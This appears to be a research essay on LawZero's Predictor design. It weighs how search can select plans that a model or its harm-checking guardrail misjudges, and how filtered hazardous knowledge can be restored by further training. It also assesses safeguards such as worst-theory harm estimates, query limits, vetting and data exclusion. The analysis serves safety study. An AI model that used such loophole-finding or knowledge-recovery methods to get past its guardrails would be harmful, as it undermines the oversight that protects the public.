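In response to worries about approximation, Bengio and colleagues argue that accuracy improves with resources, that explicit reasoning reduces the remaining error, and that users can leave a safety margin. Each would probably help, but search may undo part of the benefit.

If training with ten times as much computing power made confident errors ten times rarer, an operator would need to ask ten times as many random questions to find one. But we don't know whether errors on unusual plans would shrink as fast as other errors, since training may concentrate on typical questions.

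Bengio and colleagues say that a quick answer from the network may be "brittle out of distribution", meaning unreliable on unfamiliar queries. Explicit reasoning is slower and relies on the Explainer, the component that proposes statements relevant to a query. This method samples several sets of statements, uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each statement is and what would follow from it, and averages the results.

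For instance, the network's quick answer for a wheat plan might be 0.85. The Explainer proposes the statement "the roots reach the deeper soil by June". The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.2, and says that the plan works with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. The reasoned answer is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The disagreement with 0.85 shows that the quick answer is unreliable. For this method to overrate a plan, the Predictor must also be wrong about the intermediate statements. But all of the probabilities come from the same network. If its predictions about how roots grow in this soil are wrong, sampling more statements may repeat the error, and a search that uses the reasoned scores will favour plans whose scores are too high.

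If Q is within 0.05 of Pₙ and the station wants the ideal probability to be above 0.8, it can add a safety margin by accepting only scores above 0.85. Bengio and colleagues show that this is correct except with some small probability β, the chance that Q and Pₙ differ by more than the margin. A search can select those exceptions. If the network gives 0.97 to a plan whose ideal probability is 0.01, no practical margin will exclude it.

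The Predictor could also estimate its own accuracy. For example, it can assign a probability to the statement "The ideal posterior for this plan is above 0.8", which is either true or false even if the harvest is uncertain. An operator could reject a plan that scores 0.85 if the Predictor gives this statement a probability of only 0.4. This works unless both probabilities are wrong.

If the reply is right, attackers benefit too. In the table of real hits, making false ratings a hundred times rarer raises the share for the hardest goal from 1 to 50 per cent. The improvements that would make LawZero's accuracy claim hold under search would also weaken the natural limit.

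### How to test it

Bengio and colleagues leave the empirical validation of epistemic caution to future work. To test whether the Predictor's confidence holds up under search, researchers would have to compare plans that have the same score but were selected differently. They could take 100 plans from a random sample and 100 that each won a separate search, all rated at about 0.95 by the Predictor, and try them all. If the Predictor is calibrated on both groups and the outcomes are independent, about 95 plans in each should work, with a standard deviation of about two. If 94 of the random plans worked but only 70 of the search winners did, the Predictor would be overconfident about plans selected by search.

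Researchers could then repeat the test with longer searches, and with more training, explicit reasoning and wider margins. If the reply is right, the difference between the two groups will shrink. If a longer search kept restoring the difference after each improvement, that would be evidence against it. The searches need to start from different places and pursue different goals, because a hundred winners that share one mistake count as only one observation.

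In a small artificial world, researchers could calculate the ideal posterior Pₙ exactly. When the plan that scored highest in the search failed, they could then check whether Q or Pₙ had overrated it. More computing power should help only if the error came from Q.

In a test like this, a weak search can make a predictor look more robust than it is. When Feng and colleagues re-examined the earlier claims about Bayesian networks, they found errors in the code that had weakened the attacks. For one set of HMC networks, correcting the attack reduced accuracy under attack from the published 97 per cent to 2.2 per cent.

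## What stays out of an attacker's reach when predictions can be trusted?

If such a test shows that plans the Predictor rates at 0.95 work 95 per cent of the time, even after a long search has selected them, an attacker would waste few attempts but would mostly be confined to the well-supported region, as with an ideal predictor. How much this confinement hinders them depends on how large the region is and whether it contains harmful plans.

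### How far can predictions reach?

Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023), in *Is novelty predictable?*, ask how novel a protein can be before predictions about it become unreliable. They treat novelty as a matter of degree. A protein that melts at a temperature one degree higher is barely novel, while one that speeds up a reaction totally different from those of known proteins is "radically" novel. At the time, they thought machine learning might already be close to reliable for modest goals, but called radical novelty "much more elusive".

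A model's well-supported region can extend beyond its training records. Fannjiang and Listgarten point out that the problems of predicting far from the data disappear to the extent that a model captures the true causal mechanism. Nobody knows the full mechanism, but researchers can build in partial knowledge, such as physical constraints. This knowledge doesn't come from the training data, so it holds up better far from that data. LawZero wants the Predictor to average over causal theories. If that works, the Predictor's well-supported region could be much larger than that of an ordinary network trained on the same records.

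Current models of the physical world are a long way from this. *The Flip Test* (2026) gives video models pairs of nearly identical pictures that should lead to opposite futures, such as a ball just left or just right of a ridge. A model has to get both right, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. On simulated scenes, no model got more than 5.3 per cent of pairs right. Scores can fall below chance because a model that predicts the same future for both pictures always fails. The best score on real scenes was 31.3 per cent, and larger models did hardly any better. The Predictor would assess statements instead of generating video, so this is only indirect evidence about it.

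### New combinations of known steps

A wheat plan with ten steps and ten options per step can take ten billion forms, and farms have tried almost none of them. If each plan's yield were unrelated to the others' yields, farm records would be almost useless for predicting the untried plans. But if each option adds or subtracts a fixed amount of yield, a model needs only 91 numbers, one for a baseline plan and nine for each step. If pairs of steps also interact, it needs another 3,645. Several thousand well-chosen trials might then be enough to predict the yields of all ten billion plans.

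Proteins seem to behave roughly like this. Fannjiang and Listgarten cite evidence that the effects of single positions dominate, and that interactions between positions are sparse and typically weaker when they involve more positions. It is an open question whether other kinds of plan are as simple.

Unmeasured interactions determine how much confidence a new combination deserves. Suppose the station knows the effect of the option chosen at each of ten steps with a standard deviation of 0.1 tonnes, and the predicted effects add up to eight tonnes, against a target of seven. All the errors are independent and normal. If the steps don't interact, the plan has a 99.9 per cent chance of reaching the target. If each of the 45 pairs of steps has an unknown interaction with a standard deviation of 0.1 tonnes, the chance falls to 91 per cent, which many attackers would accept. At 0.5 tonnes, it falls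 to 62 per cent.

A sequence of steps can be harder to predict than a single step, because each step starts from the result of the one before. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models generally did worse on scenes where several laws of motion apply in turn than on scenes with only one. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), a survey, cites work by Kang and colleagues in which larger video models became perfect on situations like those in training but failed on new combinations. A plan can therefore be hard to predict even when each of its steps is familiar. A calibrated predictor would give such combinations middling scores, and the attacker would have to test them.

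### Are harmful plans inside the region?

A world model's predictions about large-scale harm are arguably mostly unreliable, because the model has little relevant data to learn from. Few people have tried to cause such harm, fewer have recorded the results, and developers can leave some of those records out of the training data. Some outcomes have never happened, so the model has no direct examples of them.

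However, an attacker may not need anything new. Methods that already work can do damage, whereas a station that wants a record harvest has to beat every other farm. Many of the steps in a harmful plan also have harmless uses, so ordinary research documents them, and a predictor could learn how they combine without seeing a harmful example. The attacker also needs only one plan that works, and the region where predictions can be trusted could contain one even if it excluded nearly all harmful plans.

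The case for concern seems stronger when an attacker's plan consists of well-understood steps. Such plans were limited mainly by mistakes about how the steps fit together, and a reliable predictor can confirm that the combination works before anyone tries it. The case for reassurance is stronger for unprecedented harms, particularly those that depend on something nobody yet understands.

### What better predictions can't supply

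In LawZero's 2025 design, a theory that takes 20 more bits to write down than its rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight. If the longer theory is true but no data yet favour it, the Predictor will give a low score to any plan that depends on it. New science therefore tends to stay out of an attacker's reach. This limit is strongest where progress requires an experiment that nobody has done, because a very capable predictor might itself make discoveries that need only a better explanation of existing observations.

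Some gaps in the data are also hard to fill by reasoning. Fannjiang and Listgarten contrasted proteins with language, where the text contains the information a language model needs. A list of protein sequences doesn't show how brightly each protein glows, so someone has to measure that or simulate it accurately. They expected this shortage of informative data to continue in the near future.

Chance also limits what a plan can achieve, however much data the predictor has. If hail destroys seven crops in ten, the best possible predictor gives the plan a 0.3 probability of success, and the plan still fails seven times in ten.

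People can add uncertainty of both kinds. Their reactions may depend on motives that nobody has recorded, and they may change their behaviour once they notice a plan, as in the Lucas critique. Defenders can also deliberately act at random. If an inspector draws lots each morning to choose one of ten warehouses, even a thief with the best possible predictor has at most a nine-in-ten chance of avoiding the inspection. But this limit doesn't apply to plans that give other people little opportunity to react.

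### How many attempts does an attacker get?

A low success rate protects people only if the number of attempts is limited. If 1 per cent of the selected plans work, 100 independent trials give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A laboratory that runs 100 trials a day reaches that chance in one day, while a farmer with one field and one harvest a year needs 100 years.

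Trials can also attract attention. Suppose each trial works with probability h, and each failure leads to the attacker being stopped with probability d. If they continue until one or the other happens,

chance of eventual success = h/(h + (1 − h)d).

| Share of selected plans that work (h) | 1 in 1,000 failures ends the attempt | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 53% |
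| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

If failures have little consequence and are hardly ever noticed, the attacker will probably succeed eventually even with a poor predictor, so prediction errors were never much of an obstacle. If one failure in ten stops the attacker for good, raising the success rate per try from 1 to 50 per cent increases the chance of eventual success from 9 to 91 per cent. Trustworthy scores therefore matter most to attackers who can't risk failure. But the scores can raise the success rate only if the well-supported region contains better plans. If the best available plan has a 1 per cent chance of success, even a perfect predictor can't improve those odds.

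The type of uncertainty also affects whether repeating a plan helps the attacker. If a plan fails by chance 99 times in 100, the attacker can keep repeating it. But if it scores 1 per cent because it is probably a bad plan, repeating it achieves little, and the attacker has to try different plans.

A harmless project shows how many trials automation can provide. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. The system ran more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds in six months and reduced the cost of making a fluorescent protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People chose the goal and set the constraints, and the largest improvement came when they had also upgraded some of the ingredients.

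Most researchers have nothing like this capacity. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT of 637 scientists. About 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages such as physical experiments, and 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, but it suggests that better ideas don't remove the need for slow trials.

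### Choosing the most informative experiment

Trying plans one at a time is often a slow way to learn. Suppose exactly one of 100 plans works, and each is equally likely to be the one. Trying them in turn takes about 50 trials on average. If each experiment could instead show which half of the remaining plans contains the working one, seven experiments would be enough.

If an experiment's result depends only on which plan works, and q is the probability of a positive result, the expected information in bits is

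−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

Trying a single plan that has a 1% chance of working yields 0.08 bits of information on average. An experiment that rules out half the list yields one bit, about 12 times as much. If chance also affects the result, some of the uncertainty about the result is unrelated to which plan works, and resolving it doesn't help the experimenter find that plan. To choose the best experiment, they need an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from not knowing which plan works.

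Fannjiang and Listgarten describe a common version of this approach, Bayesian optimisation. Researchers update a model after each round of measurements and often choose the design with the highest optimistic score to measure next. Several protein projects have used it successfully. The theoretical guarantees for such methods may not be very informative in practice, because engineers want to finish in a few rounds, ideally one.

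An uncertainty estimate is therefore more useful to someone who can run experiments, because they can use it to expand the well-supported region in the direction they need. Someone without a laboratory learns only which plans to avoid and which facts they still need.

AI agents are not yet good at choosing experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and graded their answers against what the laboratory had decided. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. No agent met more than 9 per cent of the criteria on experimental design, and none met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

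This weakness may be easy to correct. Reilly and colleagues took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a sentence pointing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, after which it got all five right. The benchmark is small, and it comes from a company that offers to produce such tasks. But an operator of the Predictor might not need an agent with good judgement, because they could calculate the expected information from every experiment on a list, though someone would still have to write the list.

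### Carrying out the plan

Even a correct plan can fail if the person carrying it out lacks the skill. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* describes an enormous gap between having instructions for laboratory work and being able to follow them. Practitioners close this gap by building unwritten skills, called tacit knowledge, through repetition, mentoring and many small failures.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could make up for a lack of experience. In the study, 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. The main endpoint was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with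 five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

The group with language models did better at some intermediate stages. On one core task, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so language models could have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

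So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A real project would be harder in some respects, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it allowed unlimited attempts. But newer models, more practised users and better tools could increase the benefit, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the results as a worst-case estimate. Repeating the trial for each new model would be slow and expensive. It cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

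Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the group with language models to finish, and 12 per cent of the other group. Even forecasters who know the plan find it hard to predict what people will manage to do.

A lack of manual skill was one obvious explanation for the poor results, but bad advice also played a part. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined a task in which participants had to choose components and a method before doing any practical work. Of the 60 people with language models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having the right ones, and only 12 completed the task. Laboratory notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong components in their last attempt, and another four had used the wrong method. Only 29 had made a workable choice, so

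12/60 = 29/60 × 12/29, or 20% = 48% × 41%.

A perfect predictor could raise the share of people who chose well from 48 to 100 per cent, because the choice required only computation. Overall success would then about double, to 41 per cent, if those who chose badly were as skilled at the practical work as those who chose well, though they may not have been. Even so, some of what looked like a tacit-knowledge barrier was prediction error, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those errors.

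Better prediction might even compensate for some missing skill. A station could state in the context x that a beginner will sow the field, and the search would favour plans that tolerate clumsy sowing. The Predictor would need evidence about how beginners fail, which is scarcer than evidence about how experts succeed. Researchers still disagree about how much the remaining skill barrier matters. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls it significant for non-experts, but also cites an analysis that describes it as overstated.

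The barrier is also lower for some attackers than for others. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that AI agents are increasingly good at long-term planning and at working with robots or software, but still struggle with manual technique, ambiguous physical feedback and open-ended troubleshooting. The paper's near-term concern is therefore less with novices in general than with groups, especially well-funded ones, that can combine agents with structured facilities.

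*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, likewise places the greatest risk of misuse where capable agents are combined with automated laboratories that people can use remotely. Such laboratories could replace some manual skill and make trials cheaper, which would weaken two of the remaining obstacles. But the Stanford researcher James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can mostly handle only some chemistry experiments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, concludes that existing systems cannot work unattended as a general scientist.

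## Which safeguards remain if prediction errors no longer hinder attackers?

Prediction errors hinder guardrails as well as attackers, because a search can find the plans whose harm a guardrail underestimates. Suppose a station's search produces 10,000 high-scoring wheat plans, of which 1,000 would pollute a nearby well, and the guardrail recognises 99 per cent of those. Ten dangerous plans get through, along with 9,000 safe ones. If the dangerous plans also have the highest yields, because they use the most chemicals, those ten could be the ten that the station keeps.

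A good guardrail needs harm estimates that stay reliable when a planner searches over many plans. In LawZero's design, the Predictor that scores plans also produces these estimates, so a Predictor reliable enough for the guardrail would also score an attacker's plans accurately.

Using the same posterior to plan and to check for harm partly favours the defender. Bengio points out in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that a theory missing from the posterior is missing both when the system looks for actions and when it rejects unsafe ones. If an attacker's goal is the harm itself, any plan that gets a high score for success should also get a high estimate of harm. This helps less with side effects, because the Predictor might model how a plan raises yields but not how it pollutes a well.

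### When the scaffold withholds a prediction

LawZero's guardrail compares what would happen if the scaffold released a prediction with what would happen if it stayed silent. The designers first specify a harmful event H. The scaffold then asks the Predictor for the probability of H in each case and converts both answers to log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). It withholds the prediction if

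log-odds of H after release − log-odds of H after silence ≥ α.

If release would raise the chance of H from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the difference is about 0.69. The scaffold would withhold the prediction with α = 0.5 and release it with α = 1. A rise from one in a million to two in a million gives the same difference, so the rule depends on how many times more likely the harm becomes, even if the harm stays very unlikely.

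Many small increases can add up. If each of the ten thousand answers in the crop trial's loop raised the log-odds by 0.001, every one would pass, but together they could raise the log-odds by 10. That would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and turn a one-in-a-million chance into about 2 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold, A_safe, for the whole series of releases. It limits how far the guarded system may raise the log-odds of H compared with a system that never answers. They acknowledge that the rule for single answers does not guarantee that the series stays within this limit, so developers have to check or assume that separately. If the number of releases is limited, developers could divide A_safe among them. With A_safe = 0.5 and ten thousand releases, an equal split would let each answer add only 0.00005, and the scaffold would probably withhold many harmless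 answers.

### What the guardrail assumes

The first assumption is that the developer controls deployment. The guardrail is part of the software around the Predictor, so it offers no protection if somebody else runs the Predictor without it. LawZero's formal guarantees exclude deliberate misuse, but a guardrail that the developer controls could still block some of it.

The designers also have to specify the right harm. If they specified only "the well becomes undrinkable", the station would have no protection against a plan that ruined the neighbour's soil. Bengio and colleagues would let designers describe H in ordinary language and have the Predictor consider several interpretations. But they concede that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

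Even with the right definition, the harm estimates have to be adequate. A_safe limits harm as estimated under the ideal posterior Pₙ, not actual harm. If the dataset has too little information about a hazard, the system could meet its threshold and still cause the harm. The theorems do not establish whether the data are sufficient.

Finally, giving no answer has to be the safe option. That seems reasonable for a question about wheat, but a doctor who gets no answer about a drug interaction may still have to treat the patient. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

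### Judging harm by the worst plausible theory

A guardrail that averages over theories can release something dangerous if most of the theories predict that it is safe. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee whose members each hold a different theory. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and that member may be outvoted. If the committee instead uses the highest estimate of harm from any member, that estimate can't be lower than the correct one.

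Some members' theories are less plausible than others, so the paper also accounts for the posterior. For example, three theories might differ on whether a new spray will pollute the well.

| | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Chance of pollution if the theory is true | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Product of the two | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

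The average chance of pollution is 0.042. One cautious rule picks theory C, which has the largest product, and uses its estimate of 0.60. The paper proves that, with enough independent observations from the same source, an estimate chosen this way will be at least as high as the true chance of harm, provided the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero.

The second rule does not need independent observations. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least κ times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it has kept. This is cautious only if κ is small enough. With κ = 0.04, the guardrail keeps all three theories and the estimate is 0.60. With κ = 0.1, it drops theory C and the estimate falls to 0.02, below the plain average.

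The proof shows how small κ must be. The estimate is never too low, at any time, with probability at least 1 − δ if

κ < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a million and the designers want 99 per cent confidence, κ must be below one in 100 million. The guardrail would then have to account for a great many unlikely theories, some of which will probably predict harm from harmless actions.

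Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a small simulation. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps, learning how each option's reward depended on its features. A reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the run, so the options with the best expected rewards were also the most dangerous. With a very small κ, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With κ close to 1, it rejected few actions, and the agent often died. For intermediate values, the second rule did about as well as a guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

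Even a guardrail that knew the true theory did not prevent deaths if it allowed too much risk at each step, because the risk accumulates. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk of death at each of 25 steps has a 93 per cent chance of dying. A_safe is meant to address the same problem.

These rules also require the posterior to include the true theory. In his earlier essay, Bengio considers leaving out a theory much more serious than including a false one, which would only make the system too cautious. He suggests ensuring that the system considers every theory in the scientific literature, so that it could miss only theories that people have also missed. The 2024 paper also lists approximation as an open problem, including how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimates.

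### An attacker can be cautious too

A planner can similarly rate a plan by its chance of success under the worst plausible theory. In the earlier example, extra watering works with probability 0.76 on average, but only 0.2 if the nitrogen theory is true. Suppose a mixed plan works with probability 0.6 under either theory. An attacker who can tolerate many failures would choose watering, while one who can't might prefer the mixed plan.

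Under these rules, uncertainty favours the defender. When many theories are plausible, the highest estimate of harm tends to rise, so the guardrail withholds more, and the lowest estimate of success tends to fall, so the attacker has fewer plans to rely on. More data help both the defender and the attacker, but if a plan is harmful, better data should also make the harm easier to predict. A guardrail that the developer controls therefore doesn't have to lose its advantage as the Predictor improves. The guardrail's main weaknesses are harms that nobody specified, theories missing from the posterior and copies of the Predictor that run without it.

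### Limiting the number of queries

A limit on queries does not depend on recognising harm. If plan values follow a standard normal distribution and the Predictor scores them perfectly, the expected value of the best of N random plans grows roughly as √(2 ln N).

| Number of plans scored | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(2 ln N) | 3.03 | 4.29 | 5.26 |
| Expected value of the best plan | 2.51 | 3.85 | 4.86 |

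Cutting the number of queries from 10,000 to 100 therefore lowers the best plan's expected value by only about a third. The limit is much more effective against goals that very few plans can achieve. If one plan in a million works, 10,000 random queries have about a 1 per cent chance of including a working plan, and 100 queries have about a 0.01 per cent chance. If one plan in a hundred works, even 100 random queries have a 63 per cent chance of including one. A search that learns from earlier scores can beat these odds, which makes the limit less effective.

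Reliable predictions also make each extra query more useful. In Tian's Wall task, longer searches found worse plans because the model's errors came to dominate the results. With a Predictor free of such errors, searching longer would continue to improve the plan.

A limit on evaluations hinders honest users as much as attackers. A limit of 1,000 would have stopped even the drug-design search described earlier, which needed unusually few evaluations at 10,000. A farmer who wants to compare five sowing dates would not notice it. The limit would therefore mostly hinder science and engineering, which are among the main uses that LawZero has in mind.

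### Giving coarser answers

The developer could instead have the scaffold release less detail, for example only the answers "true", "false" and "unknown" from LawZero's accuracy argument. A three-way answer carries at most 1.6 bits of information, while a probability rounded to two decimal places can carry up to 6.7.

In the crop trial's first round, most plans score near 0.1 and a few near 0.4. If "true" means above 0.9 and "false" means below 0.05, the scaffold would return "unknown" for all of these. The loop would get the same result for plans at 0.4 as for plans at 0.1, so it could not select the better ones and improve them step by step. It would have to keep trying plans until one happened to score above 0.9.

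Coarse answers protect better against attackers who need the Predictor to guide their search than against those who already have a promising idea, because an answer of "true" still confirms that a finished plan is likely to work.

Honest users lose a lot of useful information when their decisions depend on moderate probabilities. A station choosing between watering at 0.76 and fertiliser at 0.42 would get "unknown" for both. Someone assessing a dam's safety needs to know whether the risk of failure is one in a hundred or one in a million, but would get "false" for either.

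The guardrail need not suffer, because the scaffold can use the exact probabilities internally and round only what it releases.

### Giving vetted users more access

Vetted access restricts some questions, or a more capable version of the system, to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Unlike a guardrail, it doesn't depend on the Predictor's accuracy, so it doesn't weaken as predictions improve. Query limits also work better with some vetting, because the developer must know who the users are to limit each one.

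Vetting users can also make the guardrail less restrictive. Suppose the harm has a background probability of one in a million, and misusing a certain answer would cause it one time in ten. If one anonymous user in 1,000 would misuse the answer, releasing it raises the log-odds of harm by about 4.6. If only one vetted user in 100,000 would do so, the increase is about 0.69. With α = 1, the scaffold would withhold the answer from the anonymous user and release it to the vetted one.

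*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to give trusted users information about a hazardous subject when the language model itself learned nothing about it. The developer keeps the information in a separate database and connects it to the model only for those users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes another technique, which confines sensitive knowledge to a small part of a network during training. The developer can then remove that part to make a public version and keep the complete network for trusted users.

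Vetting will admit some attackers and reject some honest users. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of them with bad intentions, and the check rejects nine in ten malicious applicants and one in twenty honest ones. It would turn away nine attackers and about 500 honest people, who are likely to include students, independent researchers and others without a well-known institution behind them. The remaining attacker would have full access, so a sensible design would keep the guardrail running for vetted users too.

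### Leaving hazardous data out of training

A developer can also shrink the well-supported region by removing data about a hazardous subject before training. A calibrated predictor's answers about that subject would then be genuinely uncertain. Unlike the other measures, which restrict access to what the Predictor has learned, this one prevents it from learning the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A gentler filter used the list to find suspicious documents and a second model to judge them. This took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. When the filtered models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance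 on the excluded subject. The researchers observed no loss on unrelated tests.

The models could still use information about the subject if it appeared in the question. A predictor that receives a context x with every query could probably do the same, so exclusion mainly hinders people who lack the missing facts.

A predictor may also recover part of what its developers removed. Maiwald and colleagues tested this with models that learn from protein sequences and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. They excluded one broad class of proteins from the training data and compared models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For proteins outside the excluded class, the filtered models' accuracy improved with size 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered models' did. For excluded proteins, it improved 36 per cent as much, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 60 per cent.

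Excluding data became more effective as the models grew, because the unfiltered models improved faster than the filtered ones. But the filtered models also got better at predicting proteins absent from their training data. One protein family accounted for most of the effect of exclusion, and some others showed almost no change. LawZero's Predictor is supposed to reason from causal theories, which could let it infer more of the missing information.

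Exclusion is also less durable than these results may suggest. Maiwald and colleagues restored the filtered models' lost performance with a modest amount of further training on the excluded proteins. Exclusion in a Predictor therefore depends on control of deployment, just as the guardrail does. *DETER* (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in to test a stronger method, which also trains the model against the excluded subject. In the largest model, which had only about a billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took about 20 times as much text as after filtering alone, but the amount was still small. The paper does not claim that the results extend to hazardous knowledge.

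Filtering could also deprive honest users of medical knowledge. *DETER* relies on a classifier to decide what counts as medical, and any such classifier misses some documents and removes others by mistake. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. It says filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses, but still considers it safer than current post-training methods. It adds that a developer could later train the removed content back in fairly efficiently, for example to make a version for vetted users. *Position* (2026) objects on political grounds that the same filters let a developer suppress any information somebody considers unwanted.

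Excluding data from the Predictor's training also weakens the guardrail if it uses the same Predictor. A Predictor trained without data on a poison may underestimate the harm of a plan that involves it. The worst-theory rule reduces this problem, because a gap in the data leaves more theories plausible and some of them will predict harm. The scaffold would then withhold more answers on topics near the excluded subject, including harmless ones. Alternatively, the developer could train a second Predictor on all the data and use it only as a guardrail, but would then have to protect a more dangerous system.

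### Making the Predictor less accurate on purpose

If prediction errors hinder attackers, a developer might consider adding some deliberately. Suppose an attacker scores 10,000 plans whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the developer adds normally distributed errors to the scores. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the expected true value of the plan with the highest score falls from 3.85 to 2.72, which is still better than 99 per cent of the plans. Honest users who run the same search get the same fall in expected value, and they may also act on a confident prediction that the developer knows is unreliable.

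Errors inside the Predictor would also weaken the guardrail. Suppose releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of harm by 3, and the scaffold withholds any answer with an estimated increase of 1 or more. If the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the scaffold wrongly releases the answer about three times in 100,000. If the standard deviation is 2, it does so about 16 per cent of the time. Restoring the original safety would then require a threshold so low that the scaffold would withhold everything. Searching for plans that pass would increase the error rate further, because it would select plans whose harm the Predictor underestimates.

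Noise in a world model does not reliably hinder a planner. When Ha and Schmidhuber made their learned model of *Doom* more random, the controllers trained in it did better in the real game.

Training on false information is no more promising so far. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents on the excluded subject to make them wrong, subtly in one version and radically in another. They found no compelling evidence that adding these documents worked better than filtering alone, and the documents often raised the models' scores on the subject. The researchers suspect the documents familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess, without giving them coherent false beliefs.

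Planted false documents would fit LawZero's design particularly badly. The Predictor is supposed to treat a document as evidence that somebody made a claim, so it might discount the false ones. If it didn't, the developer would have corrupted the posterior the guardrail relies on. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody curate the data adversarially, and planting falsehoods would seem to violate this. A scaffold avoids the problem if it keeps accurate probabilities for the guardrail and returns "no prediction" to the user, who then knows that something is missing.
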